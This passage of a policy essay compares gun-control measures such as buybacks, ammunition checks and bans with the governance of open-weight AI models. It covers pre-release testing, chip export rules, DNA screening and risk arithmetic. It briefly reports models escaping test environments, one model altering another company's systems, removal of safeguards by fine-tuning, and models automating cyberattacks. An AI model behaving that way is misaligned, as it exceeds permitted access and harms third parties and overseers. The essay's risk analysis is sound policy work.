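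OpenAI had the staff and computing power to make a serious attempt, and an outside attacker in 2025 would probably have done worse. But the company was testing its own product, and attackers have had more than a year since then to improve their methods. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, so a mistake in the assessment would have had wide consequences.

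Comparing a new model with existing open-weight models is also a poor way to decide whether to release it. Suppose each new model is allowed to be 3% better at a dangerous task than the best public one. After ten releases, the best public model could be about 34% better than at the start (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34), although no single release added more than 3%. A fixed limit would prevent this, so OpenAI's comparison with its own danger level is more useful than its comparison with competitors.

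Later tests of open models have mostly examined other questions. MacCarthy cites cybersecurity researchers who found that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's system. Their finding concerns how the model behaves as released, not what an attacker could turn it into. Mishcon de Reya cites an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as evidence that how close a model is to the frontier in dangerous abilities matters more than whether its weights are open. A regulator could therefore require the most demanding tests from only a few developers.

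### Proposals for compulsory testing

In his July post, Amodei proposed requiring all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Alignment risk is the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He opposed banning open-weight models and argued that testing should determine whether they pose a greater risk. He also wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to agree.

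Massachusetts has considered two versions of a testing law. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Anthropic endorsed a bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, require public reports, and let the attorney general seek penalties in court. OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements. For open weights, tests every six months could track how much more dangerous a model becomes as fine-tuning improves, but only a test before release could stop the files from spreading.

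The federal government's current review is voluntary, and MacCarthy writes that it apparently excludes open-weight models, though little about the programme is public. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which feared restrictions on Chinese models. If the review does exclude open-weight models, it omits the releases for which testing beforehand matters most, since a company can still fix or withdraw a hosted model after release.

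Meta's plans show why the exclusion is odd. During a security test, a testing company's error let Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta intends to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that this business decision is no reason to test the new version less thoroughly.

Critics of testing say it would be pointless because users can remove a model's safeguards. MacCarthy correctly replies that users can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, but the provider of a hosted model can watch for such attempts and respond to them. A better reply is that regulators should test the model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did, so that the results would still be informative after a determined user had altered the model.

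### Cost, regulatory capture and foreign developers

Mishcon de Reya observes that a well-funded frontier laboratory can absorb testing costs more easily than a small open-source team. Data filtering is less of a problem because its cost grows with the training run. If a run costs $10 million in computing, a filter that adds 1% costs $100,000. Testing a model by fine-tuning it to its most dangerous form, however, requires specialists whom a small team may not have. Exempting less capable models solves most of this problem, and a government laboratory could test the rest.

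Regulatory capture is a more serious objection. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others fear that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from hosted models and would gain if free competitors disappeared. That is a good reason not to let them set the pass mark, though it doesn't make the argument for testing wrong. Mishcon de Reya also thinks AI laboratories shouldn't set the thresholds alone. The rule would be most open to abuse if it set a standard that hosted models could meet through monitoring but no open-weight model could meet, whatever its abilities.

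American law can't compel a Chinese developer to test a model it publishes from China. But it can make testing a condition of selling to Americans, and MacCarthy argues that this would give the United States more leverage in talks with Beijing. State laws can influence the designs of Glock's Austrian parent company because it wants American customers. Moonshot also has commercial reasons to comply, since it sells access to Kimi K3. A developer that gives its model away and wants nothing from American customers would have much less reason to comply.

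### A duty on developers or on users

A design duty transfers to AI better than a duty on users. Regulators would deal with a few companies before release, as they would under a ban on publication, instead of millions of users whose fine-tuning they mostly can't see. The ban on switches has already failed to stop their spread, and a ban on harmful fine-tuning would be even harder to enforce. Companies fine-tune models every day for ordinary work, with the same software an attacker would use, whereas a switch has almost no lawful use for a private owner.

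The duty should specify a result and leave the method to the developer. Connecticut's law depends on a particular trigger part, so a manufacturer may be able to avoid it by changing that part without making conversion much harder. A similar rule requiring developers to filter their data could become obsolete within a year or two. A measurable limit on what a competent team can get out of the released weights, like the "readily" test for derivatives, would let developers use any defence that works.

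Biology is the best place to start a design duty, because filtering has shown some success there and most users would lose little if a general model knew less about dangerous pathogens. Developers have no comparable way to remove the danger of cyberattacks and keep the model useful, so a design duty there would mostly mean testing, and a developer whose model failed would have to keep the weights on its own servers.

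## Buybacks, ammunition controls and models that cannot be recalled

Design rules apply only to guns and models that companies have yet to sell or release. A government can reduce the number of dangerous guns already in private hands by banning them and paying owners to give them up. It can also control something that owners still need in order to use them, such as ammunition. Australia's 1996 reform is the best-known attempt to reduce the number of guns in private hands.

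### What Australia did in 1996

On 28 April 1996 a gunman with semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia's states make their own gun laws, and some had resisted national rules for years. *The ‘perfect storm’ of gun control* (Alpers and Ghazarian, 2019) describes how Prime Minister John Howard threatened a referendum to take this power away from them. Within 12 days of the shooting, every state and territory had agreed to a common plan, most of which a working party had already drafted.

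The plan banned automatic and most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, along with pump-action shotguns. In most states, owners could hand in their banned guns for compensation, without being prosecuted, from 1 October 1996 to 30 September 1997. After that, anyone who still had one risked a heavy fine or prison, so the sale was in effect compulsory.

People who wanted to own other guns had to get a licence and show a "genuine reason" for each gun, such as farming or membership of a shooting club, but self-defence didn't count. Applicants had to take safety training, satisfy the police that they were fit to own a gun and wait at least 28 days. The states also agreed to register every gun and link their databases. Private sales had to go through licensed dealers, which helped keep the registers up to date.

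The Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997) puts the number of guns surrendered at about 640,000, while Alpers and Ghazarian give 659,940. Owners received about A$304 million, or roughly A$475 a gun by the auditors' count, funded by a one-off rise in a health levy. Some of the money went on items the planners hadn't expected, including at least A$7.5 million for weapons and parts that the law didn't cover and A$460,000 that the Northern Territory paid for 22 aircraft cannon.

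### The dispute over deaths

The strongest-looking result concerns mass shootings, which researchers at the time defined as attacks that killed at least five people. Australia had 14 in the 15 years before the reform and no public ones in the 20 years after it. The earlier rate would have produced about 19. If attacks had continued at that rate and happened independently, the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 100 million. However, they may not be independent, because some killers imitate others. The count also depends on the definition, which narrowly excludes a 2014 case in which a farmer shot four members of his family and then himself.

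Gun deaths in Australia were already falling before the 1996 gun reform. Macquarie University's *Australia 20 years after gun reform no mass shootings, declining firearm deaths* reports that they fell by an average of 3% a year up to 1996 and 5% a year afterwards. By 2013, that difference would have left the rate about 30% below the old trend. But homicides and suicides without guns fell even faster, so Chapman and colleagues concluded that they couldn't attribute the change to the reform.

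Studies that tried to isolate the reform's effect disagree about which deaths, if any, it prevented. Leigh and Neill (2010) compared states by how many guns they had collected and estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80%. A synthetic control study described by Degli Esposti and colleagues compared Australia with a weighted average of 28 countries and found a significant fall in homicide but not in suicide. Lee and Suardi (2008), in *Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths*, looked for sudden breaks in the death rates and found little evidence of an effect on homicide or suicide. *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018) found no additional effect on gun suicides among women and an upward shift in the trend among men.

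Lee and Suardi's result is weaker evidence than it looks because they tested for a sudden break, whereas collecting the guns took a year and changing who owned them took longer. Leigh and Neill's estimate rests on only eight states and territories and seems too large to be plausible. Ramchand and Saunders reviewed the research in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia* and found the best support for fewer gun suicides, fewer mass shootings and fewer women killed, which seems a fair reading. None of these studies can be used to isolate the buyback's contribution, though, because licensing and registration were introduced at almost the same time.

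### New Zealand, Canada and New South Wales

New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns less than a month after a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019. The buyback that followed collected 57,716 guns, according to the New Zealand National Party, then in opposition and critical of the scheme. Police had estimated that the country had between 50,000 and 240,000 newly banned guns, so the scheme may have collected anywhere from 24% to nearly all of them. The country's auditor-general praised the police's management but found compliance hard to measure for lack of data, according to 1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police* (2020). New Zealand had no register of most rifles when it banned them.

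Canada banned many "assault-style" guns in 2020, 2024 and 2025. It budgeted to buy 136,000 from individuals, according to CFJC Today's *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close* (2026). Owners had declared just over 68,000 by the March 2026 deadline, according to the Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026). PolySeSouvient, a gun-control group, says in *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026) that Alberta and Saskatchewan have blocked the buyback programme, leaving about 8,600 declared guns uncollected there. By its figures, the government can have recovered at most about 43% of the guns it budgeted for. The group also complains that the SKS, a semi-automatic rifle that it says recent mass shooters have often used, is still legal to buy.

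Owners who didn't take part have little reason to hurry. Canada's Supreme Court is due to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban, and the government has extended its amnesty until 90 days after the ruling, which it expects in 2027.

Australia has started another gun buyback. After the Bondi Beach attack of December 2025, New South Wales limited most licence holders to four guns, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). Xinhua's *Australia's NSW to launch gun buyback scheme after Bondi Beach attack* (2026) reports that the new restrictions affect up to 274,000 guns. The buyback opened on 2 November 2026. Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) reports that people surrendered 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to hand in another 8,946. Together these make up 4% of the guns affected.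 It is too early to call the buyback a failure, especially since people with valuable guns can get up to A$10,000 each if they wait until next year, compared with A$1,000 now. But only one other jurisdiction, the Australian Capital Territory, has joined the national scheme, whereas all of them took part in 1996.

### The American ban that exempted existing guns

The United States took a cheaper approach in 1994, when Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain new semi-automatic guns and of new magazines that hold more than ten rounds. People could still keep, buy and sell those made before the law. The ban expired in 2004.

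Private owners had roughly 1.5 million of these guns and tens of millions of the magazines when the ban began. Importers could also keep bringing in magazines made before the cut-off date. In a 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department, Christopher Koper found that criminals used the banned guns less often in the cities studied. But steady or rising use of other guns with large magazines offset that gain until at least the late 1990s. Koper thought any effect would take years to appear because the old stock was so large.

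Exempting existing owners makes a gun ban easier to pass and spares the government the cost of compensation. The exempt stock is also limited, because people can lawfully add to it only by importing old items, and some of it breaks or gets lost each year. An exemption for people who already have a model's weights would have no such limit, because they could copy the files for others, and an investigator couldn't distinguish a copy made before the ban from one made after it.

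### Why deleting a file proves so little

When a farmer in Queensland handed over a rifle in 1997, officials destroyed it, and Australia had one fewer rifle whether or not the farmer was honest. A government that paid people to delete model weights would have to trust them, because someone could delete a file in front of an official and still have a copy elsewhere.

Paying people to delete copies of a model would make things worse. If a government offered $100 per deleted copy, anyone could make a thousand copies in an afternoon and claim $100,000. People handed in aircraft cannon to Australia's gun buyback, which shows that they will bring in whatever a scheme pays for, even things that cost them money.

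Partial success also achieves much less with models than with guns. A buyback that collects half of 100,000 guns may make it harder for a criminal to get one. Deleting 99.9% of 100,000 copies of a model leaves 100, and any one of them can supply everybody who wants the model. The only deletions worth seeking are those from hubs and hosting companies, because they make a model less convenient to find or run.

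### Do old models stop mattering?

One reply is that governments needn't worry much about copies already in circulation, because better models soon replace them. Open models do lose their users quickly. According to Hugging Face, a new model holds attention for about six weeks, which fits the pace of releases. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, GLM-5.3 in October and GLM-5.4 in late November, so GLM-5.3 was its newest model for only about five weeks.

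However, someone who wants to misuse a model can use the best suitable one anyone has released so far, so the capabilities available for misuse can rise but not fall.

How dangerous an old model remains depends on whether its targets improve, as they can in cybersecurity. A developer of widely used software can run the newest hosted model on its own code and fix the flaws that an older open model could find. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that researchers at DeepSeek estimate they are roughly three to six months behind the best American models. Defenders with access to those models therefore have a few months to find and fix flaws before an open model of similar ability appears. This helps organisations that install updates promptly, but does little for a hospital running software that its supplier stopped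 updating years ago.

In biology there is much less to update. If a model could substantially help someone make a dangerous pathogen, people would be no more resistant to that pathogen two years later unless somebody had developed and distributed a vaccine. If anything, the old model would have become more dangerous, since more people could afford to run it.

The argument from obsolescence is right that governments should concentrate on new releases, since they can do almost nothing about old ones. It is also right that a release does little further harm if it adds no dangerous ability to what is already public. But because a mistaken release is permanent, the argument supports more caution about each release, not less. It also doesn't help with dangerous abilities that are already public. For those, a government has to look at what else a misuser needs.

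### Background checks for ammunition

Ammunition controls can affect guns that people already own, because a gun is not much use without ammunition. In 2016 Californians voted for a background check on every ammunition purchase, and the checks began in July 2019. California Insider's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on California’s Background Check to Buy Ammunition* reports that buyers whose details are already in the state's gun records pay $5 for a check, while others pay $19 for a more thorough one. All sales, including those that start in another state, must go through a licensed dealer.

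Most buyers the system turns away are allowed to have ammunition. According to a 2020 court ruling, about 101,000 of 616,000 standard checks (16.4%) failed in the first seven months, usually because the buyer had no matching gun record or had moved house. Checks of all types identified only about 750 buyers who were legally barred from having guns. The system therefore refused well over a hundred lawful purchases for each prohibited buyer it caught, though many of the lawful buyers could correct their records and try again.

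The checks may have caught few prohibited buyers partly because they deterred them. In two months of Los Angeles ammunition sales in 2004, before the law, Tita and colleagues found that 2.6% of buyers were prohibited and that together they had bought about 10,000 rounds. Under the new system, about 0.1% of checks caught a prohibited buyer. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one counts people and the other counts checks, but the gap suggests that many prohibited people stopped trying to buy from shops. They could still ask a friend, drive to Arizona or Nevada, or use ammunition they already had, which keeps for decades. A robber needs only a few rounds. No study seems to have established whether the checks reduced shootings.

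Gun owners challenged the law in a case now called *Rhode v. Bonta*. Judge Roger Benitez ruled against the checks in 2020 and again in 2024, and a three-judge appeals panel agreed in July 2025. The dispute is largely about a footnote in a 2022 Supreme Court decision that allows gun licences with objective conditions unless states abuse them through long waits or high fees. Bloomberg Law's *Court Rejects California Law Requiring Ammo Background Check* reports that the panel's majority held that a check on every ammunition purchase was too different from a licence for the footnote to protect it.

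Bloomberg Law's *Full 9th Cir. to Rehear California Ammo Background Check Suit* (2025) reported that the Ninth Circuit then set that ruling aside and agreed to rehear the case. When 11 judges heard it on 25 March 2026, they also disagreed about the footnote, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s Ammo Background Check Law Divides Appeals Court* (2026). The checks stayed in force during the appeal, Josh C writes in *9th Circuit Panel Hears Arguments on California Ammo Background Checks*. The state's biggest weakness is the 16.4% failure rate, because a check that wrongly stops one buyer in six is much harder to defend as a routine condition than one that stops one in a hundred.

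### Chips for training and chips for misuse

Model weights can't run without computing power, which makes AI chips the most obvious equivalent of ammunition. The supply of chips is more concentrated than the supply of ammunition. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent them in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence before Chinese companies can use large clusters in overseas data centres. The News International reports a threshold of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent.

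A rough calculation shows who such a threshold affects. Suppose each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The tasks below use a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens and fine-tuned on 50 million.

| Task | Operations | With 750 chips | With 8 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model from scratch | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 8 months | 62 years |
| Fine-tune the finished model | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 70 seconds | Under 2 hours |

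Training a leading model takes far more than eight chips, so the rule can delay new models. But fine-tuning an existing one can take only a single server rented for an afternoon. Running a very large model takes more hardware. Kimi K3's files alone would fill the memory of about 20 H100s, but that is still a small fraction of 750, and compressed versions need fewer. Someone who wants to misuse AI can also choose a smaller model that runs on a gaming computer. Limits low enough to stop such people would affect nearly every business and university that uses AI.

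The rule seems to have affected some Chinese companies. The News International reports that Z.ai had planned to release its 3-trillion-parameter model, GLM-5.5, in November, but that the new restrictions could delay it until at least the first quarter of 2027. Z.ai released the much smaller GLM-5.4 in the meantime. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

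It is hard to say how much of this the chip rule caused. The report appeared a week after the rule took effect, and GLM-5.5 was already late because American companies had begun to block others from distilling their models. Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. DeepSeek's researchers estimated that their lag could grow to nine months if they lost distillation completely. That estimate is about access to American models, not chips, so distillation may be the more important bottleneck for now.

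Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that export controls can gain time but can no longer decide who leads in AI. It cites Chinese models' 41% share of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, despite the restrictions. Downloads are a weak measure of how good a model is, and nobody knows what Chinese companies would have released with unlimited chips. The essay is probably right that controls only cause delay, but a delay of a few months has some value if defenders use it to fix flaws, and imposing one is easier than trying to recall a model afterwards. Chinese developers can shorten the delay by using chips from Huawei and other domestic makers, which the controls don't cover.

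### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A model's advice helps with biological misuse only if the person can get the materials. Laboratories usually order custom DNA from specialised companies, many of which screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If a company finds a match, it checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order, and it can refuse to ship. Members of the main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have agreed to do this and say they account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

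One advantage of DNA over computing as a chokepoint is that an order reveals much more about its purpose. Almost everyone who uses a chip does something harmless with it, and a cloud company can't easily identify the exceptions. But very few people have any reason to order parts of a dangerous virus, so a DNA company can question those few customers without burdening the rest, which California's ammunition checks have failed to do.

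Controls on DNA orders have less room for failure than controls on ammunition, because a misuser may need only one successful order. A single careless supplier can therefore undo the care of all the others. In the United States, screening has been largely voluntary, although a 2024 federal framework tied it to research funding. Most of the suppliers that MIT researchers tested shipped orders they should have questioned. Laboratories can also buy machines that make short pieces of DNA in-house, which a rule covering only mail orders would miss.

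| Input | Who controls the supply | What a misuser needs | Main substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition | Thousands of shops | A few rounds | Friends, other states, old stock |
| Chips to train a leading model | A few designers and manufacturers | Thousands of chips for months | Chinese chips, distillation |
| Chips to fine-tune or run a model | Many rental companies and private owners | One or a few servers for hours | Smaller models, gaming computers |
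| Synthetic DNA | Specialised suppliers | Possibly one order, plus laboratory skill | Suppliers that don't screen, in-house machines |

Compulsory screening for every supplier and every machine would close the largest gaps. It would cost most laboratories little, and it would work regardless of which AI model a customer had consulted, even one downloaded years ago. Suppliers can also improve it later. In 2025 Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported that screening software missed many versions of known toxins that AI had redesigned. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

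## How much protection a partial barrier gives

Even good DNA screening misses some dangerous orders, and no gun law stops everyone it is meant to stop. But a partly effective gun law can still save many lives. If a permit law cuts firearm homicide by 18%, as Siegel's central estimate suggests, a state with 500 gun homicides a year will have about 90 fewer. Some AI risks are different because a single successful attack could do most of the harm, so a barrier against them should be judged by how much it lowers the chance that anyone succeeds.

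### The arithmetic

Suppose N people want to carry out an attack, each would succeed with probability q, and a control stops a share p of them. That leaves N(1 − p) attackers, so

expected successes = N × q × (1 − p)

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^(N(1 − p))

In the second formula, each of the N(1 − p) remaining attackers fails with probability 1 − q, so they all fail with probability (1 − q)^(N(1 − p)). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds.

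With 100 would-be attackers, the results are:

| Chance that each succeeds (q) | Share stopped (p) | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | 99.4% |
| 5% | 18% | 4.1 | 98.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 0.082 | 7.9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.01 | 1.0% |

The 18% is only an illustration. It matches the homicide estimate, but that estimate measures a fall in deaths, not the share of attackers stopped. Nobody seems to have measured p for any AI control.

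If 100 attackers each have a 5% chance of success, stopping 18% of them prevents about one successful attack on average but hardly changes the chance that at least one succeeds. Even a control that stops 90% of them leaves a 40% chance of at least one success. If each attacker has a 0.1% chance, the risk falls almost in proportion to the share of attackers stopped, because two successes are so unlikely that the expected number of successful attacks nearly equals the chance of at least one.

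Partial controls are useful against catastrophic attacks if success is very unlikely to begin with. If an attack would kill a million people, lowering its probability from 9.5% to 7.9% would save about 16,000 lives on average, far more than most gun laws could. People often argue that partial controls are useless because one success is enough, which is roughly right if many capable people are trying.

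N and q are guesses. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) says that many risks from the most advanced AI are "not only unobserved but unanticipated by analysts". It proposes that analysts systematically generate and refine scenarios of catastrophe, since past experience is a poor guide. Better scenarios would help decide which harms to plan for, but they could not show whether q is 5% or 0.1%.

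### Substitution and unequal attackers

Substitution makes p smaller than it looks. The research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of leading models and found that some were robust while others failed quickly and cheaply. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that terrorists blocked by one model could "shop around" for another. If a control blocks a share b of attackers and a share s of those switch to an equally good tool, then

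p = b × (1 − s)

If a control blocks 90% of attackers but half of those blocked switch to a substitute, p is only 45%. With q at 5%, the chance of at least one success is then 94%, compared with 40% if nobody switches. If the substitute is weaker and those who switch succeed only 1% of the time, the chance is 62%.

The formula also assumes, unrealistically, that all attackers are equally able. Suppose 99 amateurs each have a 0.01% chance of success and one expert has a 10% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 10.9%. A control that stops only the amateurs would block 99% of the attackers but lower that chance only to 10%. This matters for the largest open-weight models, because running and fine-tuning them takes expertise. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the risk of misuse for these models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, who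 are also the most likely to get round an identity check.

Finally, the formula treats attackers as independent, but people who use the same model share its strengths and weaknesses. If a model is equally likely to be useless for some attack or to give every user a 10% chance of success, the average q is still 5%, but the chance of at least one success is about 50%, and stopping 18% of users leaves it at about 50%. A test before release that revealed which kind of model it was would be worth much more than the control on users. Attackers may also learn from one another, in which case one success makes the next more likely.

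### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

The harm from fraud, like that from ordinary gun crime, is the sum of many separate cases. Criminals already use open-weight models without safeguards to write phishing emails and malicious code, according to *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). If all fraudsters were equally active, a control that stopped 18% of them would spare about 18% of their victims and be well worth having.

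But p is probably very small for fraud, since almost any model can write a convincing email. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that people have already fine-tuned many open-weight models for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. Restricting the newest models would therefore leave fraudsters with plenty of tools. Banks and email providers are better placed to reduce fraud because they can block a payment or a message regardless of which model the fraudster used.

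Sexual deepfakes also harm people one at a time, and small obstacles may work better against them. Some of the models that Civitai banned soon reappeared on Hugging Face, but many casual users probably never looked for them there.

How much a partial barrier protects a victim depends on how many people would target her. If two classmates each have a 50% chance of making a fake picture of a girl at their school, she faces a 75% risk, and a control that stops one of them lowers it to 50%. For a famous actor with thousands of would-be abusers, the same control barely changes the chance that someone makes a fake, though she would still benefit from there being fewer fakes.

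### Cyberattacks

The harm from most cyberattacks also adds up case by case. A hospital that avoids an attack is better off even if criminals lock another hospital's files. A few attacks, such as one that shut down a power grid, would be serious enough that the chance of even one succeeding matters.

Some open models can now carry out simple network attacks on their own. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models finished it in six or seven. K3 was also much weaker at turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It ran code of its own choosing in none of 41 tasks, while the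 strongest models did so in 20 on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

One success in ten is a rough estimate, and an attacker who fails can run the model again. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 65% after ten attempts and 88% after twenty. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full-length run on this network cost only about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. For cyberattacks, N should therefore count attempts instead of people, and stopping 18% of people achieves little if the rest can easily try more often.

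These figures overstate the danger to a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A real security team might notice the first failed attempt and lock the intruder out. The figures are more relevant to a small clinic with nobody watching its network.

### Biological weapons

A biological attack could be the clearest case of a harm in which one success is enough, at least if the pathogen spreads from person to person. There is much less evidence of AI misuse for biological attacks than for fraud or hacking. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that many feared terrorist uses of AI remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap and reliable tools to sophisticated ones. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled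 Terrorism Event*, by Casper and others, reports that AI developers and government institutes nevertheless treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern.

The record of bioterrorism suggests that q has been low. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that the median death toll of the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero. If q is still low, biology belongs with the 0.1% case, and a partial barrier reduces the risk almost in proportion.

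AI could raise q, each attacker's chance of success, though. Doubling it from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the chance of at least one success among 100 attackers from 9.5% to 18.1%. A control that stops 18% of the attackers lowers that only to 15.1%, and a control would have to stop half of them to cancel the increase. Open models may also be less cautious than closed ones in biology. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

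The same blog post argues for restricting open weights only after a small disaster, on the grounds that AI will make bioterrorism twice as deadly before it makes it a thousand times as deadly. By this reasoning, the first deaths would alert governments in time, and campaigners would not waste political capital on a fight they would lose. The post concedes that attacks may be too rare, and AI progress too fast, for this warning to come. This is a serious problem for the argument, because if each of 100 attackers has a 0.2% chance of success (q), the chance that nobody succeeds is about 82%. Failed plots might give some warning. But a ban after the first attack would leave every model already released in circulation, which is a good reason not to rely on waiting when the threat is biological, even if waiting is tolerable for ordinary hacking.

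### How far open models are behind

Vetting the users of closed models gives defenders a head start that lasts only until an open model catches up, so its value depends on how far behind open models are.

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding a closed model that scored about the same as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well on short cybersecurity tasks as closed models from February, a lag of four months. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. The table adds figures from CAISI (2026) and from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, including its overview page, *Open-weight models*.

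| Source | Date in 2026 | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | Overall ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Overall ability, best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The two May figures differ partly because CAISI tested one model while Epoch AI averaged over the best ones, and they used different tests. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the model was about six months behind overall. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) warns that a single number hides which abilities are behind, as the difference between AISI's two results shows.

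It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. In AISI's earlier tests, it was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so it has narrowed on that measure. But Epoch AI's overall estimate was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April. For cybersecurity, about half a year is a reasonable working figure.

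### What defenders can do with six months

Suppose 100 attackers a year each make one attempt with a 0.1% chance of success. Over two years, the chance of at least one success is 18.1%. If none of them can get the model they need for the first six months, there are 50 fewer attempts and the chance falls to 13.9%. If defenders also use that time to halve the chance that each later attempt succeeds, it falls to 7.2%. So the preparation lowers the risk more than the delay does, and its benefit continues after the two years.

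Defenders appear to use their head start. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software flaws after the release of Claude Mythos, whose early users were mostly defenders. But finding a flaw protects nobody until the fix reaches the people who use the software. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers too, and software companies will have to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

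The delay also depends on the closed model's safeguards. If attackers can bypass these, they don't have to wait for an open model. Open models may make this easier, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says attackers may be able to use them to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

### The dispute of July 2026

The arrival of Kimi K3 started a public argument about whether open models help defenders or attackers more. More than a hundred companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a 24 July letter against restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that Google and OpenAI signed after first abstaining, and that Anthropic did not.

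The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI regardless, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Open models let many teams find and fix flaws. Closed models can also fail or be breached, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

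Amodei replied on 27 July, in the post on Anthropic's website where he also proposed mandatory testing. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, he said a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

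Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Their arguments are mostly about different fields, so each side could be right about its own example. The companies write about cybersecurity, where one fix can protect millions of computers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack on itself after closed models refused to help. Amodei's example concerns vaccines and other physical defences, which nobody can send out as a software update.

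Even in cybersecurity, the companies' case is weaker for organisations that are slow to act. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

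### The case for resilience

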